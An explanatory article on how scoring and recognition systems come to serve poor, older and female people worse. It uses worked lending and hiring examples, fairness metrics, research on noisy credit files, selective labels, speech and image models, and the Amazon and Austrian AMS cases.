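# Algorithmic bias against poor, older and female users: how training data and objectives encode social advantage

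## How a scoring system is built, and how its treatment of groups is compared

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system that scores people, ranks them or answers their questions serves some groups systematically worse than others. Lenders use such systems to judge credit risk, employers use them to sort job applications, public agencies use them to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent, and the general public uses them as chatbots. Most of these systems derive their rules from records of past cases, which come from societies where women earned less than men, employers passed over older workers and banks did little business with the poor. The system's operator also chooses its goal, which can suit some groups better than others. These facts alone do not determine which groups a particular system favours, and some recent language models favour women or poorer applicants.

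Institutions sorted people by statistics long before they had computers. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) count Edmond Halley's life table of 1693 among the earliest cases. Halley tallied births and deaths in one small town to estimate life expectancy, and his estimates helped to price annuities. The textbook describes the assumption behind all such work, that an individual will follow the pattern of the aggregate, as a leap of faith. A modern credit score rests on the same assumption.

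### From past customers to a decision

An imaginary lender wants software to help it decide on loans. It starts with a table of past customers, one row per person. Most columns hold inputs, the information the lender had when the person applied, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model should predict, which here is "repaid" (1) or "did not repay" (0).

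Training fits a formula to this table. For each past customer, the formula produces a number r between 0 and 1, and a loss function turns the gap between r and the label y into a penalty. A common penalty is the squared gap, in which case training searches for the formula with the smallest total of (r − y)² over all the rows. For a new applicant, the fitted formula produces a score that estimates how often people with the same inputs repay.

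The lender still needs a cutoff, which depends on how much a bad loan costs compared with what a good loan earns. Barocas and colleagues use an example in which a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. If p is the probability of repayment, lending makes money on average when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 6, so p must be above 6/7, or about 86%. If a bad loan cost only as much as a good one earned, the cutoff would be 50%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would be refused under the first cutoff but approved under the second.

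*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), which the California Law Review published in 2016, gives the standard account of where social advantage enters this process. Barocas and Selbst wrote about hiring, and summarised their taxonomy for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law. The taxonomy applies to lending with little change.

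To build a scoring system, someone has to define "good customer" as something measurable. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, call this the problem of defining the problem, and they stress that reasonable people will disagree about the definition and that each version can affect groups differently. A Federal Reserve study of a commercial credit score labeled people bad risks if they had been late by 90 days or more on any account, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account. A borrower who lost a job, missed three months of payments and then repaid everything would fail under that label but pass if the label were "repaid in the end". People without savings are presumably more likely to be classified differently under the two definitions.

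The next source of bias is the past cases, which Barocas and Selbst discuss as learning by example. Earlier decision makers may have put their prejudices into the record. If an employer has always rejected graduates of women's colleges and trains a model on its own decisions, the model will reject them too. The sample may also be lopsided. In Barocas and Selbst's example, the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger people who also excel, so the model will probably give the older workers' strengths too little weight. This happens because the loss function adds up one penalty per row. A group that supplies 5% of the rows supplies roughly 5% of the penalties, so a formula can fit that group badly without adding much to the total.

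The inputs can be too coarse, a fault Barocas and Selbst call granularity. For example, employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about skill and leaves out capable people who went elsewhere. More detailed information often exists but costs money to collect. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether that expense justifies judging some groups less accurately, a question that has no technical answer.

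Proxies are harder to handle because the model may be working as intended. A proxy variable is an input other than sex, age or income that carries information about one of them. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon workers would quit, found that distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. It dropped the variable because distance can also track race and ethnicity in segregated cities. The imaginary lender has a similar problem with length of credit history, which may well predict repayment but also tracks age. Barocas and Selbst could find no obvious point at which such a correlation becomes worrying, or at which an input is useful enough to justify keeping it despite the correlation.

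They also describe masking, the use of innocent-looking inputs to hide an intention to discriminate, but consider it the lesser danger. Job discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little by spending money to hide it.

Barocas and Selbst divide this list between models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A lender that corrects a tainted label or a lopsided sample may well get a score that is both more accurate and fairer, but removing a proxy that truly predicts repayment does not bring both benefits. The taxonomy has no separate heading for the cutoff, though arguably it should. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 86% refuses everyone whose score lies between the two. If one group's scores cluster in that range, that group receives most of the added refusals, even though the data and the formula are unchanged.

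US lawyers sort these cases into two categories, which Gillis and Spiess (2019) explain for credit pricing in *Big Data and Discrimination*. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender puts sex directly into its pricing formula. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Masking falls under disparate treatment, and almost everything else in the taxonomy falls under disparate impact. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact is unconstitutional.

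### One set of decisions, several measures

Suppose now that the lender has its score and its cutoff, and that 100 people apply from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay a loan | 80 | 60 |
| Get a loan | 72 | 45 |
| Get a loan and repay it | 68 | 42 |
| Get a loan and default | 4 | 3 |
| Get a refusal, would have repaid | 12 | 18 |
| Get a refusal, would have defaulted | 16 | 37 |
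| **Selection rate** | 72% | 45% |
| **True positive rate** | 85% | 70% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 7.5% |
| **Share of borrowers who repay** | 94% | 93% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. The lender's selection-rate ratio is 45% divided by 72%, or 0.625. This is below 0.8, the threshold that US employment practice has long used as a warning sign, based on federal guidelines from 1978. The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind this threshold, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), though liability for disparate impact in employment remains.

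The true positive rate is the proportion of people deserving the favourable decision, here those who would repay, who receive it. The lender approves 68 of 80 such applicants in group A and 42 of 60 in group B. It therefore refuses 15% of reliable applicants in A and 30% in B, twice the rate. The false positive rate is the proportion of people who would not repay who get a loan anyway, which is 4 of 20 (20%) in A and 3 of 40 (7.5%) in B. The lender is therefore also more lenient towards A's bad risks, though whether this helps them depends on how default affects the borrower. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a paper on lending and housing, lists researchers' names for the corresponding ideals, which are "equal opportunity" when true positive rates match and "equal odds" when false positive rates match as well.

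The last row of the table shows that 94% of borrowers in group A and 93% in group B repay, so the lender can fairly say that loans to either group are about equally safe. Among people refused loans, however, group A fares worse. In that group, 12 of the 28 people refused (43%) would have repaid, compared with 18 of 55 (33%) in group B.

These figures are all correct. They differ because the groups repay at different rates, 80% and 60%, and mathematicians have proved that an imperfect rule cannot in general satisfy all the criteria at once when repayment rates differ. The lender makes the right decision for 84 people in A and 79 in B, but similar overall accuracy does not mean that the groups face similar errors. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a loan example in which every group has exactly 50% accuracy while the kinds of error differ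 severely between them.

Calibration is similar to the measure in the table's last row, but it applies to the score before the cutoff. A score is calibrated across groups if a given value corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in each group. For example, 80% of women with a score of 0.8 repay, and so do 80% of men with that score. Even if this holds at every value, the share of borrowers who repay can differ between groups, because one group's borrowers may score further above the cutoff than the other's. A calibrated score also doesn't make it certain whether a particular applicant will repay.

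A lender's scores being calibrated for each group is weak evidence that the lender took care to be fair, because calibration is close to the default result of competent training. Barocas and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict income from US census data, with no attempt at fairness, and its scores were well calibrated for both women and men. Theory predicts this result, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs.

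The same divergence appears in real credit data. Barocas and colleagues reanalysed the Federal Reserve's 2003 data on about 174,000 people, comparing racial groups using a credit score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Repayment at a given score was fairly similar across groups. Yet when they set each group's cutoff to maximise profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers. When they required equal approval rates instead, the false positive rate for Black borrowers rose to more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers.

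That second result points to a weakness in using selection rates as a target. The imaginary lender could close its gap by approving 72 people from group B at random. About 43 would repay and 29 would default, and the next model would train on a record that makes group B look worse. Barocas and colleagues compare this with the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives and then replace them when results stay poor.

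Some analysts prefer to compare people who are similar in some respect, such as women and men with similar incomes or the same education. This can be reasonable, but the result depends on how people are grouped. If an employer discriminates by demanding a degree that the job does not need, comparing only people with the same level of education will not reveal the discrimination.

No real lender could fill in the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Published true and false positive rates for loans therefore usually rest on some assumption about the people refused.

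In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology". The word "positive" causes the most confusion. In the table it means approval, but analysts who predict default often call default the positive outcome, which swaps false positives with false negatives. For a fraud score, the false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the score flags, so a high rate is bad for the group that has it.

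### Three claims inside the word "bias"

Someone who calls the lender's score biased may mean that outcomes differ between the groups, that errors differ, or that the difference is unjust. People often switch between these claims, but each needs different support. Selection rates are enough to show that outcomes differ. Showing that errors differ also requires knowing who would have repaid. The numbers in the table can show that a difference is unjust only when combined with a moral premise. *Fairness and Machine Learning* covers the moral questions in a separate chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, which discusses why anyone should object to group differences and which groups should count.

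The lender can respond that group B's applicants repay less often, so an even-handed rule would give them fewer loans. That answers a charge of careless prediction but does not explain why they repay less often. If group B consists of women whose employers underpaid them, an accurate score carries the effects of the employers' wrong into lending, and people disagree in good faith about whether the lender owes the women anything for it.

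People also disagree about whether error rates should be equal across groups. Critics of equal error rates observe that when groups repay at different rates, even the best possible score will generally make errors at different rates, so forcing equality means predicting less accurately for some group than one could. Defenders answer that error rates show which groups the mistakes harm most, and that publishing them gives lenders a reason to collect better data on the groups they misjudge. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if one uses error rates to diagnose problems without making equal rates a target.

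All of this assumes that the label can be trusted. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) objects that a better fairness figure does not prove justice if discriminatory judgments under an earlier system produced the label. The problem can arise even when the record is accurate. If the lender had charged group B higher interest for years, more of B's borrowers would have defaulted. Every default would be real, but a score with equal error rates would still measure people against a history that the lender helped to make.

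### Sex, age and poverty

The three groups differ considerably in how easily any of these claims can be proved. Sex is the easiest to study because employers and public bodies often record it. It also has wide legal protection, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 names it alongside race, religion, marital status and age. But the supply of data is shrinking. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to end the yearly reports, begun in 1966, in which large companies broke down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex.

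Age is on the same list, but the law sometimes lets decision makers use it. US credit rules allow a statistically sound score to include age if it does not count an older applicant's age against them. Age also has no natural dividing line, so an analyst must choose where "older" starts, such as 40 or 65, and a gap that is obvious with one cutoff can disappear with another.

The Act's list does not include poverty, apart from a provision for people whose income comes from public assistance. Lenders openly use income as a sensible guide to whether someone can afford the payments, and a person refused for earning too little will usually have no claim of discrimination. Outside lending and welfare, few systems record income, let alone socioeconomic status, which also covers education and occupation. An auditor checking how a hiring tool treats poor applicants therefore generally has to guess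 which applicants are poor.

Many people belong to all three groups, and checking one trait at a time can miss how a system treats them. For example, a lender might approve 70% of younger women, 40% of older women, 40% of younger men and 70% of older men, with equal numbers in each category. The approval rate would be 55% for women, men, younger people and older people alike, even though older women fare far worse than older men. Barocas and colleagues note that one can always treat each combination of traits as a group, but that doing so does not capture the distinct disadvantages such people may face. Combining traits also quickly leaves little data on each group. Among 1,000 applicants, if half are women, a fifth are over 62, a fifth are poor and the traits are independent, only 20 people are all three, so a single loan decision changes their approval rate by five percentage points.

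## Missing and noisy records

A model can misjudge people because it has little information about them, even when every label in its training data is correct. In lending, this usually happens because a person's credit file, a credit bureau's record of their loans and payments, is short. A lender knows much less about someone who has held one credit card for a year than about someone who has repaid two car loans and half a mortgage.

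### The pull towards the average

Suppose that every applicant has a true creditworthiness, and that the score a lender observes equals this true value plus some random error. The spread of the true values is the signal variance and the spread of the errors is the noise variance. If both follow bell curves, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

estimate = mean + k × (observed − mean), where k = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

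With no noise, k is 1 and the lender can use the observed score without adjustment. As noise grows, k falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the average.

Two applicants both have an observed score of 660. The mean is 600, the signal variance is 2,500 and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is at least 620. One applicant has a long file with a noise variance of 625, so k is 2,500/3,125, or 0.8. The estimate is 600 + 0.8 × 60 = 648, and the lender approves. The other has a short file with a noise variance of 7,500, so k is 0.25 and three quarters of the weight goes to the average of other people. The estimate is 615, and the lender refuses.

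The table shows how often the lender would approve applicants of different true quality.

| True creditworthiness | Approved with a long file | Approved with a short file |
|---|---|---|
| 660 | 92% | 41% |
| 600 | 16% | 18% |
| 560 | 0.5% | 8% |
| All applicants | 33% | 21% |

Good applicants with short files lose heavily, while weak ones gain a little because an error sometimes raises their estimates above the cutoff. The two groups have the same true quality, and about 34% of each truly exceed the cutoff of 620, but the lender approves a smaller share of short-file applicants because noise bunches their estimates around the mean of 600. With a cutoff of 580, the bunching would have the opposite effect, and the lender would approve 79% of short-file applicants and 67% of the rest.

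Training produces this pull towards the average without anyone programming it in, because a formula that took extreme scores from short files at face value would have larger squared errors. The resulting estimates would also pass a calibration check, since short-file applicants with an estimate of 615 do average 615. If people with short files repay less often on average, the pull is towards a lower number. With a mean of 580 for that group, the second applicant's estimate would drop from 615 to 600.

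### Noise in American credit scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this effect in US mortgage lending in *How Costly is Noise?*. They obtained anonymised credit files for 50 million people from the credit bureau TransUnion, covering 2009 to 2017, and linked them to property records and a marketing database. Using TransUnion's income estimates, they counted the bottom quarter of applicants as low-income.

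The researchers judged refused applicants by whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. This is a rough proxy for mortgage default. Among people who got a mortgage, the measure identified only 35% of those who fell behind on their mortgage payments.

Their main accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a score ranks a random person who repaid above a random person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, reached 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones. It reached 0.863 for white applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants.

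To test whether the formula itself was at fault, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 365,000 applicants. Their most accurate model had an income gap of 0.077. Training a separate model for each income group left a gap of 0.074. Weighting both groups equally, which should help if averaging the loss gave the smaller group too little weight, left a gap of 0.076. Better modelling of the same records therefore removed almost none of the gap.

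Differences in credit records explained much more of the gaps in the score's accuracy. Blattner and Nelson sorted files into nine types by thickness, whether they included a mortgage and whether they showed past defaults. Low-income and minority applicants more often had the types of file that predict poorly, and this accounted for 53% of the income gap and 46% of the minority gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. A serious past default also made a file less informative, and 36% of low-income applicants had both a thin file and a serious default, compared with 14% of other applicants.

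The other half of the gap is harder to explain. It was largest among people with no default on file, so the difficulty is in predicting a first default. Adding records of payday loans did not help. Blattner and Nelson suspect that poorer people's incomes are more volatile. If that's right, no credit file could close the whole gap, because it can't include future layoffs.

They then modeled a mortgage lender using the formula above, extended to two signals, and simulated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. Minority applicants' approval rate rose from 37% to 45%, which closed about half of their gap with other applicants. Low-income applicants' approval rate rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%. The share of approved low-income applicants who should have been refused fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but the share of refused ones who deserved a loan rose from 6.2% to 8.6%.

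This gain is surprisingly small given how much less accurate the scores were for poor applicants. Part of the reason seems to be that noise in the score accounts for little of the problem in the lender model. The model's estimates imply a k of about 0.90 for low-income applicants and 0.98 for the rest, far above the 0.25 in the worked example, which describes an individual with a very short file. The model also estimates that low-income applicants differ less from one another in true risk, which makes them harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson advise more caution about the low-income estimates than the minority ones because the data behind them are weaker. The finding that scores are less accurate for poor applicants looks solid, but the claim that better records would get many more of them a mortgage looks weak.

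### Rent and bank-account records

Short credit histories mainly affect young people. Renters with low or no credit scores are more likely to be under 25 and to live in low-income neighbourhoods, according to NLIHC, a US coalition for affordable housing. Older applicants have usually had time to build a record, but a widow whose loans were all in her husband's name would face the same difficulty as a 22-year-old.

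Rent is an obvious addition to credit records, as it is often a poor household's largest regular payment and credit bureaus have traditionally ignored it. GlobeSt's *Rent reporting emerges as a must have amenity for credit conscious renters* (2025) describes a randomised trial of rent reporting by the Urban Institute, a US research organisation. Tenants in affordable housing volunteered to have their on-time payments reported, and the researchers had this start immediately for some and after four months for the rest. Immediate reporting made tenants more likely to have a VantageScore and to reach 601, the start of the "near-prime" range. The trade newsletter CRE Daily's *Rent Reporting Helps Renters Build Credit Faster* says that the share of tenants with a score rose by 12 percentage points and that such services usually cost about $5 a month.

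Tenants gain a score almost automatically here, because VantageScore needs only one month of history on one account. Reaching a near-prime score means more, but neither result shows that tenants got loans or repaid them.

*Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City article, uses a 2024 household survey to estimate how rent reporting would affect all US renters. About 43% of renters probably have low or no credit scores and have kept up with their rent, so they could see relatively large improvements. Another 17% have low or no scores and have fallen behind. They might gain modestly if landlords report only on-time payments, but some would lose if landlords also report missed ones. This second group makes up 31% of renters who could not get as much mainstream credit as they wanted or had turned to lenders such as payday shops. These figures are rough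 upper limits because Toh inferred how much credit history people had from their own descriptions of their credit scores. She also notes that many renters in earlier studies still had subprime scores after their rent was added, probably because many of them were risky borrowers.

More data can also hurt poor people outside the credit market. *Even the Catch 22s Come with Catch 22s* (National Consumer Law Center, 2024) quotes an account of landlords automatically rejecting tenants with decent credit scores over past late rent payments, sometimes just one. Toh points out that reporting only on-time payments does not fully prevent this, since a landlord can infer a missed month from a gap. Most US landlords are allowed to report rent without the tenant's consent if they inform the tenant.

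Bank-account records show a person's income, reserves and spending. Commercial credit scores already use these records. VantageScore launched a score in May 2024 that combines account data with credit files, according to American Banker's *How Experian scores thin-file borrowers with cash-flow data*. Applicants with thin credit files give up more privacy, because an applicant with a long file can get a loan without showing anyone a bank statement.

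The benefits so far look modest. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study from the non-profit FinRegLab that JPMorgan Chase and Capital One helped fund, compared scoring models on about 425,000 people. A traditional model with credit-bureau data approved 65.2% of them at a cautious cutoff. Adding bank-account data raised this by 0.5 percentage points, switching to machine learning by 2.5, and doing both by 3.0.

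Accuracy improved more for people with incomes up to $51,000 than for those above. The AUC gap between the two groups shrank from 0.049 under the traditional model to 0.041 with machine learning, and to 0.037 when bank-account data was added. This suggests that modelling matters somewhat more than Blattner and Nelson found. For the lower-income group, the most consistent benefit was that the models approved fewer people who went on to default, which spares borrowers a bad debt but doesn't widen access to credit.

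Bank-account data should most help people without a conventional credit score, but the sample included only about 2,000 of them, too few for reliable results. Zhao and Cochran believe a more representative sample would have shown larger gains, which is plausible but untested. They also measured default only on accounts that lenders had opened, so their data contain no outcomes for applicants whom every lender refused.

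### Applicants whom the lender refuses

This last gap is the problem of selective labels, and it can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2% if every rejected applicant had received a loan and repaid it, and 89% if none had repaid.

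The simplest response is to train only on accepted applicants, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls naive. Suppose that 100 people with short files apply to a bank and 60 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and approves the 20 who seem most reliable, of whom 18 repay. The recorded repayment rate for short-file borrowers is now 90%. A model trained on the files without the interviews would predict a 90% chance of repayment for all 100 applicants. They would all clear the imaginary lender's 86% cutoff, and 40 would default. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as the harder case, because the decision maker saw something that is missing from the data. Without further assumptions, an analyst can then determine only a range for a model's performance.

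When a bank wrongly refuses a group of borrowers, the error tends to last. The bank would discover that it had lent too freely when loans went bad, but it gets no repayments from people it refused that could prove it wrong, so its next model trains on data with the same gap. A refusal also denies people with short credit files the loan that would have lengthened their records. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit today produces unequal credit records later.

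Auditors also need the missing outcomes of rejected applicants to compare true positive rates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes filling them in with a second model's predictions while keeping the real outcomes for accepted applicants. The audit's accuracy then depends on the second model, which has to learn from accepted applicants.

Banks have long used similar methods, called reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. An earlier analysis, which the paper's author co-wrote, applied a statistical correction to the same applications. The new paper concludes that the data cannot identify what the correction is meant to correct, so more than one answer fits them. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that reject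 inference over repeated rounds of retraining can raise overall accuracy while the share of true cases that the model catches collapses.

Obtaining real outcomes is better. Blattner and Nelson did this partly by tracking refused applicants' other loans and partly by using a side effect of bank regulation. US examiners periodically check whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly rejected. Among low-income borrowers, 13.8% of these extra borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.7% on average. Among higher-income borrowers, the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%. These rates give no sign that banks held poor applicants to a stricter standard, though the 13.8% estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

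A lender can also create the evidence by approving a few applicants it would otherwise refuse. Blattner recommends such experiments in an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business and says some financial technology firms already run them. The imaginary lender could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants it would have refused. If 60 repay, the repayment rate among all such applicants is probably between 50% and 70%. Each bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, so the experiment's net loss would equal the profit on 180 good loans. The 40 people who default would also have damaged credit files.

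A cheaper design favours the more promising cases without excluding the others. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes one for insurers, who find out whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. A model can learn the wrong pattern if insurers always investigate the most suspicious claim, so the paper recommends choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to predicted fraud. A lender could choose applicants the same way, using predicted repayment. Keeping the loans small would also limit the damage from defaults, although small loans reveal less about who could manage a large one.

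### Photographs and voices

Image and speech recognition systems face a different kind of missing record. The input may be clear, but the training data contains too few examples like it. Similar gaps may also affect how language models answer less educated users.

For images, the standard test is Dollar Street, which pairs photographs of everyday objects in homes around the world with each household's income. A poor household may cook over an open fire, which looks nothing like the cookers in most photographs online. In 2023, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea found that CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, generally gave higher scores to photographs from richer homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found the same pattern and also tested captions that describe an object's function, such as cooking food, instead of its name.

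Newer image models do not appear to be closing the gap. *STAMP* (2026) compared many of them on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The better models were more accurate for households at every income level, but their accuracy rose by more percentage points for richer households. The models tested match pictures with labels, so the results may not apply to chatbots that accept photographs.

The evidence on speech recognition is much less consistent. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine systems on about 43,000 English recordings and measured the share of words each got wrong. The worst-served age group varied by system. Speakers aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate with OpenAI's Whisper and the lowest with Alibaba's Qwen3. Error rates differed by socioeconomic status with every system, and the worst-served group's rate ranged from 1.13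 to 2.17 times that of the best-served group. Such ratios need careful reading because they can grow even when results improve for everyone. Qwen3's larger version, for example, had the lowest error rate of all nine systems for Black speakers but also one of the widest relative gaps between Black and white speakers.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) found that the youngest speakers generally had the most errors and that men had more than women. But its age groups covered different ages in different cities, and the paper advises against reading the results as effects of age.

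These results don't show how well the systems serve people over 65, because the oldest groups that Ginjala and colleagues could test were 46 to 65 in one collection and people in their fifties in the other. Studies of elderly speakers exist, but they seldom include younger people recorded in the same way. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) reports that Whisper's large model got 8.6% of words wrong in older people's spontaneous speech and tended to drop their hesitations. The same model got 1.9% wrong on a standard set of clean read-aloud recordings in Ginjala and colleagues' tests, but 11% wrong on a crowd-sourced collection with speakers of many ages. Recording conditions could therefore explain the whole gap between 1.9% and the older speakers' 8.6%.

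*Decoding while Adapting* (2026) adjusted Whisper to individual speakers in a set of English recordings made for dementia research. This lowered the error rate by 0.61 percentage points, a relative reduction of 3%, which implies that Whisper still got about one word in five wrong. The speakers were old and many had dementia, so the figure does not represent older people in general. It does suggest that some of the people most likely to need help would find a voice-operated service hard to use.

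## Training labels that record past discrimination

A model can learn prejudice even from complete and detailed records if the outcomes they contain are prejudiced decisions. An employer that wants software to find good workers usually has data on whom its managers hired, not on who is a good worker. A model trained on that data learns to predict the managers' decisions, including any prejudiced ones.

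### Predicting who was hired

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for a job, and half of each group could have done it well. The managers hired all 50 capable men but only 30 of the 50 capable women, and rejected everyone else. Every applicant also took a skills test that perfectly identified who was capable.

The employer trains two models to predict the label "was hired", using the squared penalty from the lending example. One model's only input is the test result. Managers hired 80 of the 100 capable applicants, so this model scores each capable applicant 0.8 and everyone else 0. The other also has an input that indicates the applicant's sex, such as a first name. It scores capable men 1, capable women 0.6 and everyone else 0.

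The employer then tests both models on 200 other applicants whose records it kept out of the training data. The same managers had treated these applicants in the same way.

| | Test result only | Test result and first name |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a capable man | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Score for a capable woman | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total penalty, judged by "was hired" | 16 | 12 |
| Total penalty, judged by "can do the job" | 4 | 8 |

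The model that discriminates scores better when tested on new labels, because they reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. It is twice as bad at predicting ability, but the employer has no record of ability to test it against.

The amount of harm depends on the number of vacancies. With 80 places, the employer takes the 50 capable men and then 30 of the capable women, which reproduces the old gap exactly. With 50 places, it takes only men, which makes the gap far worse than the one the managers created. With 100 places, it hires every capable applicant and the gap disappears.

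Most standard fairness measures are little help here because they are calculated as if the labels were correct. Suppose the 20 capable women whom the managers rejected were exactly those with a career break on their résumés. A model given career breaks as an input could predict every one of the managers' decisions correctly. For both sexes, its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate would be zero. The selection rates would still differ, at 50% for men and 30% for women, but an auditor would need separate evidence of ability to show that prejudice caused the gap.

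Training on performance ratings instead of past hiring decisions would be an improvement only if the ratings were fairer than those decisions. Ratings exist only for people who were hired, and the managers who hired them often write the ratings. Even sales figures can mislead if a manager gives the best customers to men.

### Amazon's résumé tool

In October 2018 Reuters reported a case at Amazon that closely resembled Barocas and Selbst's example of the women's colleges. An Amazon team had started building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

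By 2015, according to Reuters, Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to treat particular terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would sort applicants by sex in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

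Reuters based its story on accounts from five unnamed people who knew the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Reuters did not say how large the penalty was or identify any woman who lost a job because of it.

It is also unclear what label Amazon's models were trained to predict. Reuters described only patterns in a mostly male pile of résumés, though people often retell the story as one about a model that copied prejudiced hiring decisions. If the models rewarded resemblance to past applicants, they could have learned to penalise the word "women's" from those résumés alone, even if Amazon's managers had treated every applicant fairly. Reuters also reported that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, so Amazon had other reasons to drop it. The case illustrates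 well how a model can infer an applicant's sex from wording, but it is weak evidence about biased labels.

### The Austrian job-chances model

The Austrian public employment service, AMS, released much more about its own model. In 2016 it began work on AMAS, a system that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. AMAS was meant to help divide training and other support more efficiently, and AMS planned to require its advisers to use it from January 2021.

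*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes a method that used two labels for job seekers' success. The short-term label required at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term label required at least 180 days of work within two years.

The published formula is a logistic regression for the short-term label. It adds up a coefficient for each characteristic that applies to a person and converts the total, z, into a chance of success, 1 / (1 + e^−z). The starting point is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, good health, a background in service work and a steady job history, who lives in a district with a strong labour market. His z is 0.10, which gives a 52% chance of success.

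A coefficient is easier to interpret as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and a coefficient of b multiplies them by e^b.

| Difference from the starting point | Sum of coefficients | Odds ratio | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 0.87 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 | 0.75 | 45% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 0.50 | 35% |
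| Woman aged 50 or over with care duties | −0.99 | 0.37 | 29% |

Care duties alone had a coefficient of −0.15, an odds ratio of 0.86. The model counted them only for women, so they did not lower a single father's predicted odds.

Being 50 or over halved a person's odds, while being a woman lowered them modestly. Work history generally had more weight than sex. For example, an earlier period of unemployment of 180 days or longer had a coefficient of −0.80. AMS stressed the weight of work history when defending its choice of inputs. But work history also reflects who past employers were willing to hire and who stayed home with children.

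AMS sorted people into three bands. The high band contained everyone whose short-term chance was above 66%, and AMS expected them to find work with little support. The low band contained everyone whose long-term chance was below 25%. Everyone else was in the middle band, where AMS meant to concentrate its support.

Descriptions of the support the low band received differ. AMS wrote that outside organisations would give these people the more intensive individual support they needed, to free its advisers' time for the middle band and for job placement. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that the low band would get no support measures from AMS. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a court later found that people in the low band kept access to 90–95% of measures but not to expensive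 specialised training.

These rules make it hard to tell whom a lower score hurt. If the man at the starting point also had one short spell of unemployment in the previous four years, his chance would rise to 68%, which would put him in the high band. An otherwise identical woman would have a chance of 65% because of the deduction for her sex. That deduction would work in her favour, since it would put her in the middle band and entitle her to more help than him.

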